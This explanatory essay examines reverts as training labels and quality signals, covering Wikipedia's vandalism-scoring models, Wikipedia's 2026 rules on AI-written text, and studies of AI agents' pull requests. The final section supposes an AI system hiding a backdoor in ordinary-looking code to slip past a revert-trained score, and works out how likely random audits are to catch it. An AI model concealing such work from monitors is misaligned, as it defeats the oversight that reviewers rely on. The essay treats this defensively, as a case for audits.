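A developer can train a damage model on past reverts, which are plentiful and free, or ask people to label a sample of edits. The ORES team asked volunteers to label edits on a page that hid who had made each one, to reduce prejudice against certain kinds of editor. Volunteers could also separate vandalism from honest mistakes. Patrollers want to stop a vandal but help a newcomer who has misunderstood a rule, and a revert can look the same in both cases. Labelling is laborious, though, because some models need tens of thousands of labels.

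Newer "revert-risk" models learn from reverts. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) describes one that covers 47 languages, which would be hard with hand labels. Its developers filtered out edit wars, where a revert may show only that two people disagree.

Reverts are also coarse labels. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a model for Wikidata, a fact database related to Wikipedia. The model trains on each change within an edit separately, but every change gets the label of the whole edit. If someone corrects a birth date and adds a false occupation, and another editor undoes both, the correct date becomes a training example of reverted work. Damage that nobody noticed enters the training data as sound work.

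### Bias against unregistered editors

Soon after ORES launched, users reported that it was too likely to flag edits by unregistered editors as damaging. The developers tested this by scoring the same edits again as if unregistered people had made them. One type of model then flagged nearly all of the edits as damaging. Another, built from many small decision trees, still separated good edits from damaging ones, so the team could fix much of the problem by switching to that type. Some bias remained, and in one example, changing only the editor's status raised the estimated chance of damage from 6.1% to 8.8%.

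In a comparison by the multilingual model's developers, ORES flagged unregistered editors' work at 20.02 times the rate for registered editors, and the new model flagged it at 9.54 times. The corresponding ratio for actual reverts was 7.93.

The new model is much fairer by that standard, but the standard comes from what patrollers did, and they may check unregistered people's work more often or judge it more harshly. A model that matched the 7.93 exactly would reproduce any such prejudice. It would then send patrollers back to the same people, which would produce more reverts for the next model to learn from. Labeling by hand with the author hidden avoids part of this problem.

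### Choosing a threshold

To use a score, patrollers need a threshold above which an edit gets checked. With one ORES threshold, they could skip 88% of edits and still catch 75% of the damaging ones. Only 21.5% of the flagged edits were damaging. That is acceptable when a person checks each one, but a program that reverted them automatically would mostly remove edits that weren't damaging.

A volunteer on the Spanish Wikipedia made roughly this mistake with PatruBOT, a program that reverted every edit above a certain ORES score. The threshold was too low, and puzzled editors complained. Volunteers audited the bot's reverts together, agreed that it made too many mistakes, and had an administrator block it. Its replacement uses a higher threshold.

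Samwalton9-WMF (2023), in *Revert prediction data request*, asked fellow Wikimedia staff how a revert-risk model would perform in such a bot. They tested it on English Wikipedia edits from January 2022, when editors reverted 288,768 edits, or 12% of the total:

| Minimum risk score | Edits flagged | Flagged edits that editors had reverted | Share of all reverted edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 234,217 | 45% | 36.5% |
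| 0.95 | 89,821 | 57% | 17.6% |
| 0.98 | 17,967 | 75% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 3,655 | 89% | 1.1% |

The top row could suit patrollers, who would find over a third of the reverted edits by checking about a tenth of all edits. A bot would need something closer to the bottom row.

At 0.98, editors had left 25% of the flagged edits in place. The staff called these false positives, but some may have been damage nobody had caught, and someone would have to read them to find out.

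Wikimedia estimates Automoderator's error rate by counting how often someone other than the original author undoes one of the bot's reverts. That gives about 1%, though it misses wrongful reverts that nobody noticed or bothered to undo.

The term "false positive rate" can also cause confusion. Wikimedia calculated a threshold for the German Wikipedia with a false positive rate of 15%, meaning that it would flag 15% of all unreverted edits. Because most edits are sound, the sound edits flagged at such a threshold can easily outnumber the bad ones.

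### Links suggested by a machine

Wikimedia also uses reverts to judge Add a Link, a tool that suggests words in an article that could link to other articles. A newcomer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The Wikimedia Foundation's *2021 Add a Link Experiment Analysis* (2021) reports a controlled experiment with 130,179 accounts on ten Wikipedias. The experiment counted an edit as constructive if nobody reverted it within 48 hours. Wikimedia reports that the tool made newcomers 16.6% more likely to make a first article edit.

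Patrollers sometimes found the tool frustrating because it gave them more edits to check, and English Wikipedia's editors asked for a gradual rollout. In September 2025, Wikimedia extended the tool from 20% of newcomers to all of them. Wikimedia Foundation's *Product Analytics* compared the month before with the month after, using edits by registered users with at most 100 edits. The share of edits that survived 48 hours rose from 82.9% to 83.7%. Based on the published counts, reverted edits fell by about 900, to roughly 29,500, so patrollers were not reverting more edits overall.

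But this was not a controlled test, and the average covers all of these users' edits. Adding a link is easier than writing a paragraph, so a tool that produces more link edits can raise the average without improving anyone's writing. A similar problem affects an earlier comparison on Wikipedia's Growth Team features page, which reports that editors reverted about 13% of suggested edits of all kinds, compared with 28% of newcomers' edits in general.

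A good average can also hide a mistake that keeps coming back. The Wikimedia Foundation's *When a Link Suggestion is reverted* describes an editor who had to remove the same wrong link from the article on Cecil Duncan three times. The link led to a hockey association that existed only from 1906 to 1909, but the article meant a similarly named one from the 1940s. The tool stops offering a suggestion if a newcomer rejects it, but if a newcomer publishes it, the tool counts a success and ignores any later revert.

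The team has considered two remedies. The tool could stop offering any link that someone has reverted, which needs no training. Or developers could train the suggestion model on reverted links as bad examples and retained links as good ones. Blocking reverted links would have prevented the repeated work on Cecil Duncan and is much less likely to have side effects. Training the model might also prevent similar mistakes in other articles, but it would teach the model that every link nobody checked was correct.

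### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Reverts of AI-written text have become harder to interpret. On March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia editors accepted a rule against using large language models to write or rewrite article content. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. The old rule covered only new articles written from scratch. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports of problems with AI text had been overwhelming editors.

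Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content has two exceptions, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes. Editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, if they check the results and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other languages. The German Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in February, with nearly two-thirds of participants in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

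An editor can now remove a paragraph because a model wrote it, even if it is accurate, and a paragraph may survive because it looks human. The English Wikipedia's rule warns editors not to judge by style alone, since some people write like language models, and directs them to check whether the text meets Wikipedia's content policies. Even so, the survival of AI text there since March 2026 partly measures how well the text avoids detection, so a company should not use survival as a score for its model's writing.

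### Predicting at merge which code will change

A software team might want something like a revert-risk score when it merges an agent's work. *Will It Survive?* tested whether a model could predict which of 6,661 files changed by agents' pull requests would change again by the end of 2025. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random file that changed again above one that did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

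A model that used the words and symbols in each file reached 0.70. A simpler one reached 0.78 using only the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months.

Neither model helps a reviewer much. Almost 80% of the files changed, often for reasons unrelated to faults, and the better model mainly picks out large, busy files that the team probably knows about already. The code-based model was also poor at finding the lines that would change. Of the 10% of lines it ranked highest in each file, 36.7% later changed, compared with 39.7% of the longest 10% and 30.1% of a random 10%. Predictions of when a file would change were only slightly better than guesses.

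Predicting faults would be more useful but seems difficult. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent pull requests that later needed a verified fix looked much like the others at merge. The main exception was the number of commits. Within the same project, pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A team could reasonably give a second review to pull requests with unusually many commits.

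In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) predicted an earlier event, the deletion of agent-written methods during review. They followed 12,343 Python methods from the opening of a pull request to its merge, and developers deleted 2.6% of them in that time. Their model used 23 features, such as a method's length and the number of words in its name, and reached an AUC of 0.871.

The model found 82.5% of the methods that developers had deleted individually, but developers had kept about 95% of the methods it flagged. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 27% of all methods. A reviewer could start with those and see most of what colleagues would want to delete, but a flag alone doesn't justify deleting a method.

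GPT-4o identified only 2.6% of the deleted methods by reading their code. Well-written methods can be unnecessary, and in one case the developers had deleted a method that GPT-4o expected to survive because it was readable and followed good programming practice.

### When nobody looked

About three-quarters of the pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied had no revisions between opening and merge. This could mean that the agents did good work or that nobody examined it closely. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review, although people may have read some of the code without commenting.

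In Xia and Miller's study of 177 projects, each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with about a 6% increase in "agentic maintenance burden", how fast agent code changes relative to human code in the same project. Reviewers may catch problems that developers would otherwise have to fix later.

However, the evidence is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no increase to about 12%, and the six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The measure also counts every kind of change, not just repairs. A team in a hurry might skip reviews and rewrite a lot of code without one causing the other.

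He and colleagues, in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that developers later reverted did not rise. The AI-assisted work may have been as good as before. But an unchanged revert rate could also hide a decline in quality if people had less time to find faults, as in this invented example:

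| | Before | After, same quality and checking | After, worse quality and less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty pull requests | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share of faulty ones that someone finds and reverts | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Reverted | 30 (3%) | 60 (3%) | 60 (3%) |
| Faulty ones still in place | 70 | 140 | 340 |

The revert rate is 3% in every column, but more than twice as many faults remain in the last column as in the middle one.

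Requiring a person to approve every piece of work does not catch errors if the person approves without checking. In a 2025 simulation, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors, and often sent the faulty drafts unedited. The researchers knew these drafts were faulty only because they had planted the errors. A company that judged drafts by how much doctors edited them would have counted the faulty ones as successes.

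### Random audits

To tell good work from unexamined work, a company can check a random sample of what people have kept. Suppose that two projects each merge 1,000 AI contributions, and each reverts 30 of them within 90 days, all for serious faults. The company picks 100 surviving contributions at random from each project. It gives them to engineers from outside the project, with enough time to test them properly:

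| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverted within 90 days | 30 | 30 |
| Still in place | 970 | 970 |
| Serious faults in 100 random survivors | 2 | 15 |
| Estimated faults among all survivors | 19 | 146 |
| Estimated share of all faults that the project had caught | 61% | 17% |

The revert rates are identical, but most of Project B's faults probably remain undetected. The samples are small, so the true fault rate among survivors could be about 1% to 7% in Project A and 9% to 23% in Project B. These ranges are still enough to conclude that Project B needs more review.

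Auditors miss some faults too. The company can estimate how many by planting known faults in copies of the code, as the researchers did with the doctors' messages. If the auditors find 80% of the planted faults, the 15 faults they found in Project B's sample suggest that it contained about 19.

Audits can also check a risk score. Suppose a score flags 1,000 of 10,000 contributions and engineers have time to check 500. They check 400 random flagged contributions and find 80 faults, then check 100 random unflagged ones and find 3. From these samples, they estimate that there are 200 faults among the flagged contributions (20% of 1,000) and 270 among the unflagged ones (3% of 9,000).

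So more than half of the faults may be in work that the score did not flag. The estimate for unflagged work is rough, since 3 faults in 100 checks is compatible with anything from about 90 to 760 faults in 9,000. But if the engineers had checked only flagged work, they would have had no estimate for the rest. They must also estimate the faults in each group separately before calculating the overall rate. Dividing 83 faults by 500 checks gives 16.6%, while the correct estimate is 470 in 10,000, or 4.7%.

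The random checks also provide training data for the score. If the score is trained only on faults found in flagged work, reviewers will keep checking the same kinds of work, much as patrollers using a revert-trained model can keep checking edits by unregistered editors.

### Where reverts come too late

Wikipedia can publish edits before anyone checks them because editors can easily restore the old text. When an AI agent sends a payment, emails a customer or deletes the only copy of a database, the action may be impossible to undo. A person should approve such actions beforehand, with enough information to judge them. A delay can sometimes make an action reversible, for instance if the software holds outgoing emails for an hour or keeps deleted files for a month. Records of past mistakes can still help decide which actions need approval, but the first serious mistake may do permanent harm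 before there is any record to learn from.

Security flaws are also a poor fit for this method, because an attacker may find a flaw before any maintainer does, and removing it later does not recover stolen data. If an agent puts a password in a public project, deleting the line leaves it in the project's history, so the owner has to change the password.

A team can scan for some of these problems before merging, without waiting for a revert. One example is known vulnerabilities introduced through outside software packages. Xia and Miller found that agent contributions introduced these at 1.10 times the human rate per changed line, in addition to the weaknesses that their scanner found in agent code.

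Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. A score trained on past reverts flags work that resembles what people have already caught, so someone hiding a backdoor (a secret way into a program) would try to make it look ordinary, as would an AI system trying to avoid detection. The Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted for years had passed an initial check by looking ordinary.

A random audit gives ordinary-looking work the same chance of inspection as anything else. If a company audits 5% of contributions and an agent hides something in 50 of them, there is a 92% chance that auditors will open at least one of the 50, though they still have to recognise what was hidden. If the agent hides something in only one, the chance is 5%. For code that handles passwords, payments or the agent's own permissions, a company should therefore review every change before merging it.
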